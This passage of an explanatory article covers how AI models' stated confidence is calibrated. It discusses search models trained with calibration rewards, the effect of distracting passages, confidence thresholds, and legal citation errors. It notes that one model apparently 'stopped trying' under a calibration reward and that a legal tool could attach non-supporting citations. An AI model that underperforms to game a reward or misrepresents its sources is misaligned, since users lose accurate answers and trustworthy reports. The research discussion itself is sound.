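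The researchers suggest that the difference lies in the feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. A legal database can likewise return a real case on the right subject with nothing to indicate that it is the wrong one.

Xuan and colleagues then trained the search model with the Damani reward. Its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. The small model may have stopped trying because the reward gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 when correctness alone counts. Trying is still better than giving up in theory, since any chance of being right brings an average reward above zero.

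Xuan and colleagues avoided most of the loss in accuracy with a reward that gives at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong one. Accuracy recovered to 46%, and the calibration error was 0.30, still well below the original 0.53.

*NOVA* tested which kinds of passages distort a model's confidence. The researchers gave models a passage containing the answer, then added two others. Passages that were on topic but did not answer the question raised the models' confidence and made it a worse guide to which answers were right. Even irrelevant passages had this effect. Passages supporting a false answer worsened calibration the most, because the models became less accurate while their confidence stayed about the same.

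Researchers fine-tuned four open models on about 2,000 examples. Each model learned to judge whether each passage directly answered the question and whether the passages agreed before giving an answer and a confidence level. The average calibration error fell from 0.405 to 0.296. Training on only the answers and confidence levels, without these judgments, helped two models and made the other two worse, so explicitly judging the passages seems to have been important. The trained models also became better at judging whether a passage was useful, and three of the four kept or improved their accuracy.

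Of all the training methods here, this one comes closest to checking whether a source supports a claim. But when no passage helps, it teaches the model to answer from memory. That is sensible for a trivia question, but a legal tool that answered from memory and then attached the closest matching document would misapply the citation. A legal tool would also need a rule to omit the citation or say that it found no authority. The researchers did not score citations, and they acknowledge that they have not tested legal or biomedical searches.

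### Choosing when to answer

A tool can withhold every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions it still answers. Raising the threshold reduces coverage and should also reduce errors, provided wrong answers tend to have lower confidence.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. For the earlier example chatbot, a threshold of 0.9 would cut coverage to 60% but lower the error rate only from 32% to 30%. If better training taught the chatbot to state its true accuracy on each group of answers (0.70 and 0.65), it would be perfectly calibrated, but no answers would meet the 0.9 threshold.

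Confidence thresholds did no better with real legal citations. In the test on European and Saudi data-protection law, withholding every response with a confidence below 0.8 would have stopped only eight of the 90 wrong citations.

The search experiment by Xuan and colleagues shows what a confidence threshold could achieve if confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. On 1,000 unfamiliar factual questions, the small model with ordinary training gave 348 right answers and 652 wrong ones, at an average confidence of roughly 96%. After training with the Damani reward, it gave only 212 right answers, but its Brier score was 0.027. A wrong answer stated at 0.9 or above adds at least 0.81 to the total squared error, so the model can have given at most about 33 such answers. A user who accepted only answers at or above 0.9 would have avoided nearly all the errors, but would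 have received at least 136 fewer correct answers than the original model gave.

How confident a tool should be before it answers depends on the use. If a wrong citation does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the tool should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A lawyer looking for ideas might set the threshold much lower and read every case.

The threshold also has to apply to the model's confidence in the citation, not just in the conclusion. Otherwise, the *Miranda* answer would pass no matter how high the threshold was set.

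### What developers say they train for

At least one leading laboratory, Anthropic, lists calibration among its aims. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises part of the system card, a technical document published with a model, for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026. According to the summary, honesty and fewer hallucinations were core training objectives. In the card, honesty includes calibration, which the summary describes as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty.

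A developer could pursue that aim with a scoring rule, human ratings or examples of cautious answers, and these could affect stated confidence very differently. A model may also guess less often but still attach inaccurate percentages to the answers it gives. Without published calibration scores, users can't tell whether a model that says it is "90% sure" is right nine times out of ten.
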